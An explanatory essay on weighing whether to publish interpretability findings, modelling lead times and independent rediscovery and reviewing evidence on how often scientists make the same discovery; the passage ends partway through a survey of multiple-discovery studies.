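# Counterfactual impact and independent rediscovery in decisions to publish interpretability findings

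## The decision to publish and the question of who else would find it

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs. Researchers examine the network's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input. Some findings could help people make AI systems safer, and some could help make them more powerful, so a team with a new result has to think about who should see it.

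Suppose a team has worked out how a language model represents many more concepts than it has neurons. The result would make models easier to inspect, but it might also show engineers how to get the same performance from less computing power. The team can share it privately with a dozen trusted colleagues, post it on a forum where many readers care about AI safety, put it on the preprint server arXiv, or submit it to a machine-learning conference. Somebody on the team will probably argue that other groups are working on the same problem and would solve it within the year anyway. If that is right, keeping the result secret would delay those groups only briefly. The counterfactual impact of publishing is the difference between what happens if the team publishes and what would have happened otherwise, and the team member is claiming that this difference is small.

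### What interpretability researchers find

Much of the field's work concerns features, patterns of activation that correspond to a concept a person can recognise. Single neurons are hard to read because a model spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. In May 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported millions of features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers used dictionary learning, a method for finding patterns of activation that recur across many contexts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to represent each of a model's activations using a few features that are easier to read. One feature was active on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in several languages, including English, Japanese and Russian. When the researchers amplified that feature, the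 model brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question.

A circuit is a set of connected features through which a model computes an answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic describes asking a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The model first activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected these to a separate representation of Austin as the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit behind a prompt of tens of words.

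Researchers can also look for a steering direction, a list of numbers that they add to a model's activations to push its outputs towards or away from a trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) explains how to find one for sycophancy, meaning insincere flattery. The researchers have a model produce flattering and non-flattering responses, record the activations for each, and take the difference as the vector v. Steering then replaces the activations a with a + αv. The model flatters the user more when α is positive and less when it is negative.

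That last formula shows how one finding can serve opposite ends. Anthropic's work on hallucination, where a model makes up information, is a milder case. Anthropic found a circuit in Claude that makes the model decline to answer by default, and a feature for known names that switches this circuit off. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the feature can misfire, and the model makes up an answer. Using this finding to prevent the misfires would make the model more truthful and also a better product.

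The larger worry is that general knowledge of how networks work could suggest better designs. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that interpretability has already led to better models. He cites Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 used a new method for attributing a network's outputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. He says he has no comparable success for safety. In his example, people noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become extremely sycophantic from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of circuits or activations helped to fix it. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because Potts counts free-form analysis of networks as interpretability when it led to better models but does not give the same credit to the free-form analysis that found the causes of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

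### The 2023 debate over publishing

In the spring of 2023, safety researchers Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether findings in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's actual mechanisms, could advance capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Others on the LessWrong forum continued the discussion through the year, with posts such as *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* in May and *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* in July.

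Hobbhahn and Chan's case for publishing starts from the difficulty of alignment. If solving it takes many people who build on each other's work, secrecy makes success less likely, and it hurts newcomers most because they don't see privately shared documents. Publication also brings criticism, and authors who expect it check their results more carefully. Academics need papers for their careers, and conference papers attract people who had never heard of the field. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that publishing looks robustly good as long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment, but that this is often hard to predict.

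They described three routes by which a finding could produce a capabilities externality, an unintended contribution to making AI more powerful:

- **Direct insight.** An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where this had happened, though in one (the SoLU paper) the more readable network lost almost nothing in performance.
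- **Motivation for new work.** A capabilities researcher reads the finding and gets an idea from it. They had two examples, both papers whose authors confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, was a core motivation.
- **Faster iteration.** A tool that reliably detects whether a network has learned some concept lets engineers adjust training and check the outcome sooner.

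Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged that such cases were rare. Most capability advances, they said, had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few drew on interpreting concrete networks. This did not reassure them, because they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. Finding only two cases might therefore mean only that the tools were not yet good enough to help much with either.

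They also argued that the importance of findings is heavy-tailed, meaning that most lead to little and a few have enormous effects, as the original paper on the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) probably did. They gave superposition, the packing of many concepts into few neurons, as a possible future case. A breakthrough there could greatly improve understanding and also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power. If importance is heavy-tailed, a handful of publishing decisions account for most of the consequences, and a team that has published five minor results without harm has learned very little about what a major one would do. This also limits what anyone can learn from averages over past findings.

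Hobbhahn and Chan set out four tiers of publishing, in order of increasing effort and readership, and recommended that teams choose among them case by case. They called this differential publishing.

| Tier | Who reads it | What the tier offers |
|---|---|---|
| Private document or preprint | A small circle whom the authors trust to keep it confidential, usually without newcomers | Comments from the people most likely to use the work for alignment |
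| LessWrong or the Alignment Forum | Probably the public venues with the highest share of readers who care about alignment | Open discussion, but little academic credit |
| arXiv | Anyone in machine learning | The minimum for academic recognition |
| Conference | A wider and more mixed audience | Academic reputation |

Findings can spread beyond the tier in which they were released. After a Twitter thread went viral, academics in interpretability shared Neel Nanda's work on grokking, the sudden shift in some networks from memorising examples to solving the general problem. A move down the table is also permanent, because nobody can withdraw a result from the internet. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore advised caution by default, especially with foundational insights. They saw less risk in methods for detecting what a network represents, and very little in a paper that reports another circuit.

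Some organisations made tiered release a policy. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every project as secret, private or public, because alignment work can produce insights into capabilities. Apollo Research, the auditing organisation that Hobbhahn directed, adopted differential publishing in 2023, keeping every new project secret until someone makes the case for opening it up. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) kept that default.

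Hobbhahn and Chan's post makes two points under the heading "Counterfactual considerations". One is that interpretability might matter so much for alignment that publishing is worth some gain in capabilities. The other is that if capabilities are going to improve, it is better that they improve through understanding than through scale and trial and error, since the resulting models may be easier to interpret. Both points compare a world with the publication to a world without it, but leave out the possibility that another team would publish the same finding anyway. Apollo's stated criteria, which weigh a project's security needs against the benefits of sharing, also leave out this possibility.

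### The rediscovery test

The rediscovery test fills this gap by comparing two dates. For any group of readers, let T₁ be the date the group gets the finding if the team publishes now, and T₂ the date it would get the finding if the team kept it private. The lead time is L = T₂ − T₁. Under this test, the team's decision is responsible only for what changes because the group has the finding earlier by L.

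This splits the colleague's remark into the question of how soon others would find the result and the question of whether the time gained matters. A short lead time settles the matter only if the time gained is unimportant. Suppose L is eight months. If the first team publishes, a company that uses the finding to train models more cheaply has its cheaper model up to eight months sooner. A safety team that needs the finding to examine a model due for release in six months will have it in time only if the first team publishes.

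Lead time also differs from reader to reader. A company whose researchers found the result last year and kept it private gains nothing from the publication, while a university group that had not found it may gain years.

The research group Convergence Analysis proposed a similar rule of thumb earlier, in 2020. It suggested that people who hold possibly dangerous information ask first how potent it is, and then how "counterfactually rare" it is, meaning how many others already have it or would soon get it anyway. Rarity depends on how much specialised knowledge the discovery takes, how counterintuitive it is, and how strong the incentives to find and share it are. If rarity is low, secrecy achieves little, and effort should go into controlling how people use the information. The group noted that the same reasoning applies in reverse to beneficial information. Rarity corresponds closely to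 the first question of the test. Potency matches the second less closely, because a finding can be highly consequential even if having it eight months sooner changes nothing.

The closest formal treatment is *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing AI research helps people misuse it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider "counterfactual possession", whether a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, hear it from other attackers, or read it when another research group publishes. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A company that wants a stronger model, though not an attacker, could acquire a withheld finding in the same three ways.

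Shevlane and Dafoe then rejected part of the test. They held that a researcher should disregard whether another group is likely to publish, and ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every team with a risky result publishes because it expects someone else to do so soon, each prediction comes true because the other teams made it too. That is a good reason for a field to adopt a common rule. But the argument does not change when the next group will publish, and a team that cannot bind the others still has reason to want to know when that will be.

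### Rediscovery, replication and copying

Estimating an answer to the first question requires cases of independent rediscovery, where a second team reached a finding without learning it from the first. Two other events look similar and are more common.

The first is replication. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the weights of the larger versions for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that they did so to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. The episode is evidence about how long weights stay secret once people know that a model exists and what it can do, but it provides very little evidence about when the students, or anyone else, would have come up with such a model without knowing about GPT-2.

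Copying or building on published work is even further from rediscovery. In 2025, Anthropic released software that lets anyone trace circuits in popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). The number of groups that use it measures how useful the release was, not how soon any of them would have written it themselves.

The order of publication dates is often not enough to show whether a later result came from an earlier one or both came from a common source. After Anthropic's first success with dictionary learning on a very small model in October 2023, other researchers applied similar techniques to somewhat larger models, as Anthropic later noted. They may have taken the idea from Anthropic or, just as possibly, from classical machine learning, where Anthropic had found it. Withholding the 2023 paper would have delayed them in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

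A rediscovery also doesn't have to match the original in detail. A company that would have reached a similarly useful insight another way gains little from the publication, even if no other team would ever have written the same paper. Publication itself is the hardest obstacle to estimating when others would have made a finding, because once they can read it, no one can observe when they would have found it on their own.

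## What publication changes if the finding would have come anyway

A simple model can show how much the value of publishing a finding depends on when other teams would have reached it. The model assumes that other teams rediscover a withheld finding at a constant rate, and that each month of having it earlier has a fixed value. It is only an illustration, and its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not taken from data.

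### From a rediscovery rate to a lead time

Suppose a team withholds a finding, and other teams find and publish it at a constant rediscovery rate of h per year. Over a short time Δ, the chance that someone publishes it is about hΔ, so the chance that nobody does is about 1 − hΔ. A period of t years contains t/Δ of these intervals, so the chance that the finding is still unpublished at the end is about (1 − hΔ)^(t/Δ), which approaches e^(−ht) as Δ shrinks. The average wait until someone publishes it is the area under that curve, which is 1/h years.

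With h = 1.6 per year, the average wait is 7.5 months. This is also the expected lead time for a reader who would otherwise get the finding only when somebody else published it. About half of the waits end within roughly five months, but a fifth last more than a year, so an estimate of seven or eight months can be far off for a particular finding.

A constant rate also implies that a finding kept secret for a year is no closer to rediscovery than it was on the first day. That is probably wrong for most findings, because the rate should rise once the models, tools or earlier results they depend on become widely available.

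The team's uncertainty about the rediscovery rate, h, matters more. Suppose it thinks h is equally likely to be four a year or one every four years. The expected wait is 3 months in the first case and 48 in the second, so the average is 25.5 months. Averaging the two rates instead would give about 2.1 a year and a wait of under six months. A real chance that nobody else is close accounts for most of the expected lead time, even when the most likely outcome is a quick rediscovery.

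### What a short lead time changes

Suppose each month of earlier access brings a benefit b through its effect on safety and a harm c through its effect on capabilities. If everyone gains the same lead time of L months, the net value of publication is L × (b − c).

If b = 1 and c = 3, publication is worth −60 with a lead time of 30 months, −15 with 7.5 months and −2 with one month. A shorter lead time reduces the loss from publishing a harmful finding but never turns it into a gain. It also reduces the benefit of publishing a beneficial one. "Others would have found it anyway" is therefore a reason to care less about the decision, but doesn't by itself favour either choice.

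The sign depends on b and c, and people disagree about both. Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers how openness affects the arrival of superintelligent AI. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if such an AI would greatly reduce the death rate, even a modest speed-up could matter a lot to someone who gives priority to people alive today. For that person c might be negative, meaning faster capabilities are a benefit. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations would care more about whether the speed-up left less time to prepare.

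An argument in early 2023 about a different kind of research depended on the same quantities. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its outputs. A critic commenting on the post credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities. Christiano answered that people had underestimated language models and would have realized it sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out. He called replaceability "a huge correction term" and suggested asking instead how many dollars of investment had moved forward, and by how long.

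Christiano guessed that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and both estimates were rough. Accounting for replaceability made the estimated acceleration smaller, but both men still thought the release had caused some.

Much of their disagreement was about whether RLHF had an easy substitute. Christiano thought that ordinary supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The critic pointed out that apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people, no other capabilities lab had set up its own RLHF training in the year and a half before ChatGPT. He later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have had only supervised training and behaved much worse. The Bing example is some evidence against an easy substitute, though it relied on an outsider's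 guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treated Christiano's post as an example of a "dangerous argument", namely that work on capabilities matters little if others would do it shortly afterwards. Conjecture thought such work does much more harm than it appears to. Exponential growth alone would not explain this, because it does not lengthen a lead. If capabilities double every year and a finding moves the whole curve forward by a month, capabilities are about 6% higher at every later date, so the absolute gap grows, but each milestone still arrives one month early. Conjecture could still be right if a month becomes very valuable later on, or if many small accelerations add up.

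### When safety and capabilities gain different leads

The sign can change once different readers gain different amounts of time. Let Ls be the lead time for safety work and Lc the lead time for capabilities work. Let p be the pass-through, the share of the capabilities lead that reaches the later progress depending on the finding. Publication is then worth

Ls × b − p × Lc × c.

With b = 1 and c = 3, as before, three sets of assumptions give these results:

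| Assumption | Ls (months) | Lc (months) | p | Value of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides gain the same lead, and all of it passes through | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 − 18 = −12 |
| Safety work gains a much longer lead | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Little of the capabilities lead passes through | 6 | 6 | 0.2 | 6 − 3.6 = +2.4 |

Leads of ten and two months could arise quite easily. A group can get a withheld finding by discovering it or by reading another team's paper, and the two rates add. Suppose other teams would publish the finding at a rate of one a year. A small safety group that would discover it by itself at a rate of 0.2 a year would wait an average of 12/1.2 = 10 months. A company with a large research staff that would discover it at a rate of five a year would wait an average of 12/6 = 2 months.

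Bostrom used the same constant-rate assumption in a note on large and small research groups. If each researcher reaches a given idea at a rate of r per year, a group of n researchers will reach it within y years with probability 1 − e^(−rny). With r = 0.1, ten researchers are about 2.5 times as likely as one to reach a particular idea within five years, and about 100 times as likely to reach all the ideas for a project that needs five. Bostrom called this model too simple to be realistic, but it seems right that secrecy holds back small groups most, because large groups can find the missing ideas themselves.

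Likely rediscovery favours publication if safety researchers are in small groups and capabilities researchers are in large ones. The case is weaker if the concern is companies somewhat behind the leaders, which could use the finding but not discover it. For example, two leading companies might already have the finding, while a dozen others could use it but haven't discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this level of capability the "Goldilocks zone" and warn against judging a release by the most capable actors alone.

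Who gains also depends on what the team releases. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it. Code does more for less capable groups, since capable ones can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help those who cannot afford the training. Publishing a paper but withholding the code is therefore not always the cautious choice. If the worry is about well-staffed companies, they get what they need from the paper, while small safety groups are left without a working tool.

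Safety work may also gain less from openness than capabilities work. Bostrom expected safety research to be fairly open anyway, so a general increase in openness would speed up other AI research more. He added that safety work might be harder to divide among scattered contributors. But he thought outsiders might be especially useful for safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do. Outsiders might also be more willing than a company's own staff to work on safety as a public good. The opposite would hold for an unusually altruistic group, since the people joining in would be less conscientious than its own members. Bostrom noted that most groups will probably regard themselves as unusually altruistic whether they are or not.

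The safety lead also depends on what the team would do instead of publishing. In the second row of the table, publication is worth +4 compared with complete secrecy. If the team can share the finding privately with the same safety groups, and nothing leaks, it gets the whole +10 without the loss of 6. Publishing afterwards would only add that loss. Private sharing rarely reaches everyone who could use a finding, so the real comparison would be closer. Still, a team that has already sent its draft to every safety group it can think of should not count those groups' benefit again when deciding whether to publish.

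All of this assumes that safety researchers can act on what they learn. The ability to act on a discovery varies a great deal across the cases that Shevlane and Dafoe compare. A software company can often write a patch and send it to users within weeks, so learning of a flaw early helps it a lot. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and complete countermeasure short of giving up master keys, so each month of warning helped the owners much less. An interpretability finding resembles the software flaw if it lets a developer detect and remove a dangerous behaviour. If it only suggests that such behaviour is possible, b may be small for a long time.

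### How much of a lead reaches later progress

A few months can matter greatly when a finding lies on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a project will finish. Suppose a field will make five discoveries in sequence, a year apart, and each prevents 100 deaths a year once people know about it. If publication brings the first discovery forward by six months, the other four also arrive six months early. Each then prevents 50 deaths that would otherwise have occurred, so publication prevents 250 deaths in total, even though all five discoveries would have come six months later without it.

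Other findings have slack because the work that uses them also depends on something else. Suppose a company needs both an insight and a new data centre before it can train its next model. Publication gives it the insight in month 2 instead of month 8. If the data centre opens in month 12, training starts then either way, so the pass-through, p, is zero. If it opens in month 5, training starts in month 5 instead of month 8, so three of the six months pass through and p is 0.5. If the data centre is already running, training starts six months earlier and p is 1.

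Compute is the usual example of a bottleneck in AI, but a shortage of it raises the pass-through for findings that reduce the compute needed. A method that gives the same performance for a tenth of the computing power would let the company train the model on the hardware it has. A team that assumes a low p because of a bottleneck should check whether its finding loosens that bottleneck. A low p would be a bad assumption for an insight into superposition that led to more efficient architectures, as Hobbhahn and Chan imagined.

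Pass-through is also low for tools that speed up work without being essential to it. Suppose an interpretability tool makes capabilities research 25% faster and becomes available six months early. In those six months, researchers do work that would have taken 7.5 months without the tool, which puts them 1.5 months' worth of work ahead. If the tool had arrived on the later date, they would have used it to do that extra work in 1.2 months, so every later result arrives 1.2 months early. That is a fifth of the six-month lead, which gives the p = 0.2 in the table.

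The table applies p only to capabilities, which favours publication. The same tool might also speed up safety research by only 25%. If a fifth of the lead passes through on both sides, the third row becomes 0.2 × (6 − 18) = −2.4, and publication is harmful again. A low pass-through favours publishing only if capabilities work can do without the finding and safety work can't. This is sometimes true, because a company can improve a model by trial and error without understanding its internal mechanisms, whereas a safety team that wants to know whether a model is hiding something may have few other ways to find out.

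Bostrom argued that if the most dangerous stage of AI development is still far off, whatever researchers publish now would probably have spread by then anyway, so present openness need not make the final race closer. In the model's terms, an early finding has almost no pass-through to the final stage. But he also argued that a project that intends to become secret later cannot use its present openness as a credible promise to share the benefits, and that it may be easier to start out secret and open up later than to start out open and become secret.

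His argument has become harder to apply to new findings. OpenAI has announced a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If that date is roughly right, a lead of a year or more would extend well into the period Bostrom worried about.

### When a safety method has to be ready in time

A safety method may have to be ready before a certain event, such as the release of a dangerous model. Suppose the event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 24 months. If the method would be ready in month 14 without publication, the chance that it is ready before the event is 10/24, or about 42%. If publication makes it ready six months earlier, in month 8, the chance rises by 25 percentage points to 16/24, or about 67%.

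The gain is smaller if part of the lead falls outside the window. Having a method ready in month 21 instead of month 27 gains only 12.5 points. Having it ready in month 26 instead of month 32 gains nothing, because the event has already happened by then.

Publication can also bring the event closer. If the finding also saves capabilities developers six months, and the dangerous model arrives six months sooner as a result, the method gains nothing. If only a fifth of that saving carries over to the model's arrival, the model arrives 1.2 months sooner and the gain falls from 25 points to 20. For this method, a month of progress in capabilities cancels a month of progress in safety. But an earlier event also leaves less time for every other safety project, including those that have no use for the finding, which is one reason the examples here set c above b.

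In Bostrom's example, the important interval is the one between competitors. A developer needs six months after its AI is fully functional to design, implement and test a way of controlling it. In a close race, the developer might lose its lead by doing that work, possibly to a team that would go ahead without adequate safeguards.

Suppose the leading developer is eight months ahead and already has the finding. A third party publishes it, and the closest competitor moves forward by three months. The leader gains nothing, and the frontier of AI does not move. But the gap is now five months, which is too short for the leader to finish the control work before being overtaken. The competitor's three-month gain therefore has a large effect, which multiplying months by a constant value would miss.

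It also explains why Bostrom gave more weight to closer competition than to speed. He expected marginal increases in openness to have only a modest influence on how fast AI develops, which agrees with the model's result that little is at stake when lead times are short. He was more concerned that openness equalises competitors, an effect that depends on differences between their lead times.

### Effects that do not shrink with the lead time

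Some effects of publication would be almost the same even if another team were going to publish the same finding next week. These include the credit and criticism that Hobbhahn and Chan counted in favour of publishing. Publishing also helps a research organisation recruit, because researchers like to publish and build reputations, as Bostrom observed, and it lets managers compare the organisation's work with outside standards. If another team has published a similar result, a second paper shows that the result can be replicated.

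Let F be the total value of such effects. If both sides gain the same lead, publication is now worth F + L × (b − c). With F = 4, b = 1 and c = 3, publication is worth +2 if the lead is one month, breaks even at two months, and is worth −8 at six.

One version of the colleague's argument is sound. A short lead time can justify publishing a finding that is harmful on balance, because it makes the harm small enough for other benefits to outweigh it. Anyone who makes this argument should be able to name those benefits and should consider carefully who receives them. Credit and recruitment mostly benefit the team making the decision, while the harm from faster capabilities falls on everyone.

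Some benefits that seem to belong in F belong with the lead time. If another team would publish the same finding a month later, readers would criticise and test it then, so publishing first only brings that scrutiny forward by a month. If the first team stayed silent, it would still lose criticism of its own code, experiments and mistakes. That criticism is valuable, particularly for a young group, but a few competent outsiders might provide much of it in a private review.

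F can also include costs. A paper from a respected safety group may convince capabilities researchers that interpretability is worth their time, even if the result was about to appear elsewhere. Bostrom suggested that openness now could have a longer-lasting effect by establishing a norm or commitment that developers cannot easily back out of. He thought this might make the race closer, but might also encourage cooperation if developers expected to share in the benefits even when they lost.

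### When every team expects the others to publish

People used "if I don't, someone else will" to choose careers before they applied it to research findings. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced replaceability to show that a person who takes a useful job may achieve less than it seems, because someone else would have done the work. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it stood by that point but said that people still had to consider a job's direct effects and analyse the alternative more carefully. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, criticised the use of the argument to excuse work in unethical industries. He pointed out that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so when someone turns down a job there, no one else fills it.

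When a team keeps a result secret, no other team steps in to find it. The other teams don't know about the result, so they have no reason to hurry, and they will find it only if their own work was already leading there. If four teams would each have worked on the problem for another 7.5 months, publishing saves them 30 team-months of duplicated work. Bostrom listed less duplication as one way openness can speed up progress. Whether this is good depends on what the four teams work on instead.

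More seriously, the rediscovery rate depends on whether the other teams would publish. Suppose four other teams are working on the problem and each would find the answer at a rate of 0.4 a year. If all four would publish, the combined rate is 1.6 a year and the average wait is 7.5 months. If three of them would also withhold the finding, the rate drops to 0.4 and the average wait is 30 months. If all four would withhold it, the rate is zero and there is no expected date under the model.

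As a result, well-meaning teams can all publish even when they would all prefer that everyone withheld. Suppose b − c is −2 a month, and credit and the other fixed benefits are worth 20. A team that expects the other four to publish sees a harm of 15, less than the benefit of 20, so it publishes. A team that expects three of them to withhold sees a harm of 60, so it withholds. If the teams share either expectation, their choices can confirm it. When they all publish, each may correctly believe that it alone could delay the finding by only 7.5 months, although together they could have delayed it much longer.

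The rediscovery rate depends on how many other teams would publish the finding, which may be far fewer than are working on the problem. The gap is probably largest for dangerous findings, since whatever made the first team hesitate is likely to make others hesitate too. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep useful results to themselves. A crowded field can therefore have a low rediscovery rate for the findings where the decision to publish matters most.

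If five teams each have the finding, and each independently has a 20% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can take an irreversible step alone, the more likely it is that someone will, even if most of them think it a mistake. A single cautious team can do little about this beyond talking to the others, if it knows who they are and can do so without giving the finding away.

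Shevlane and Dafoe prefer a rule for the whole field but, as in the lead-time model, they take into account a reader's own ability to discover the finding. Applying their approach to the example with ten and two months means keeping the rates at which the safety group and the company would discover the finding themselves, but dropping the rate of one a year at which other teams would publish it. The safety group's wait then grows from 10 months to 60, while the company's grows only from 2 months to 2.4. A rule of publishing is therefore worth 60 − 7.2 = +52.8, compared with +4 for the single decision.

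Here the field-wide view makes the case for publication much stronger. It would make the case much weaker if the readers who could not find the result alone were the ones likely to misuse it, the situation Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind. In both cases the rule has many times the effect of any one team's decision. Few interpretability teams can rely on the single-team figure alone, because the field is small and its members read each other's policies.

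## How often scientists find the same thing independently

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at evolution by natural selection. Such cases are called multiple discoveries, or multiples. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton gathered more than 260 and claimed that multiples were the rule. He argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation, and that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). His evidence included Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death. Other scientists made them again without having seen his work.

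The words "in principle" make the claim hard to test, because no one can tell from historical records whether someone else would have made a discovery if the first discoverer had not published it.

### Lists without a denominator

A list of multiples cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. For example, 260 multiples would be 26% of 1,000 comparable discoveries made over the same period, but only 0.026% of a million.

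Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, also pointed out that historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Suppose two teams solve a problem. If no one else was working on it, each probably had a good chance of success. If 18 other teams tried and failed, each team's chance was closer to 10%, and one team working alone would probably have failed. A list of multiple discoveries would show the same two successes in both cases. Merton warned that if funders supported only one or two teams per problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" within a given period. The same is true of any field so small that only one or two teams work on a problem.

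Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, instead took a fixed list of about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and searched for rival efforts on each. He found a plausible rival for 105 inventions (55%), counting workable descriptions and serious failed attempts. For 72 inventions (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock apparently began working on after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

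These shares are high, but they cover only inventions that changed the world, so they are weak evidence about ordinary ones. Potter also set no limit on the time between inventions. He counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent as an earlier version of the transistor, which Bell Labs sought to patent in 1948. A rival 22 years away would barely affect a team's decision whether to publish.

### Counts from whole fields

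Several researchers have tried to count repeated discoveries across a whole field or a fair sample of its work. The economist Matt Clancy collects many of these counts in *How common is independent discovery?* In the earliest, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Of these, 63% said another scientist had published a discovery of theirs first at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once.

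Those are career totals. Only 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Clancy estimates that the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%, assuming the average project was half finished. This is compatible with the career totals, since a scientist who completes 40 projects with a 2.5% risk on each has a 64% chance of losing at least one race. The 1.2% figure may be somewhat low, because a scientist who abandoned a project after losing would no longer have called it current.

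*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses better records, from the Protein Data Bank. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in this database before publication. Deposits stay hidden until their release, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure is public, they almost certainly solved it independently.

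Hill and Stein found 1,611 races to solve the same protein structure between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. A team that had deposited its structure had about a 3% chance of losing to a competitor before its own release. Clancy cites a 2020 version of the study, in which 2.9% of proteins were cases of multiple discovery.

The lead time between independent discoveries can be short. A team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited a nearly identical one a week later. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. If Irvine had kept its result private, other biologists would have waited only about two more months.

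Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to estimate the chance that a competitor would beat them between submission and publication. The 822 who replied gave an average estimate of 27%, about nine times the actual rate. Only 9% of the people invited took part, and the more anxious ones may have been more likely to answer. Hagstrom found a similar gap in *Competition in Science* (1974), whose abstract reports that about a third of his respondents worried about being beaten to a result in their current work. A researcher's feeling that somebody else is about to publish the same finding is therefore weak evidence that it will happen.

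Other methods give very different figures. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words new to evolutionary medicine, which usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new words that stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. Two papers that take the same word from another field also both draw on an earlier publication, and perhaps neither would have appeared if that work had stayed secret.

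Michaël Bikard (2020) looked for papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, a sign that both reported the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, or about one pair for every 2,700 of its 29.3 million papers. But his method could detect a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and he could read the full text of at least three papers citing both. Nobody knows how many papers were eligible. The rate would be about 0.4 pairs per 100 eligible papers if one paper in ten was eligible, and nearly four if one in a hundred was.

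The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013, United States law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else filed first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period, which gives a rate of 0.02%, even if every dispute is counted as a case of independent invention.

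That figure misses inventors who searched the patent records, saw that they were too late and gave up. Clancy therefore also looked at patents that examiners later cited when rejecting another application for lack of novelty, which happened to about 14% of patents over roughly a decade. Many applicants get past such a rejection by narrowing their claims, so he estimates that inventors fully reinvented at most 8% in a decade. He puts little weight on this number because some of those inventors may have been copying, and inventors missing from the count may have dropped their work before filing.

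*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) uses the pattern of citations around each paper to look for simultaneous discoveries in physics. Its model gives every paper a list of numbers that represents how later research uses it, so two papers that report the same discovery should have similar lists. Among 332,518 papers, there were 18,417 pairs in which each paper was the other's closest match and both appeared in the same year.

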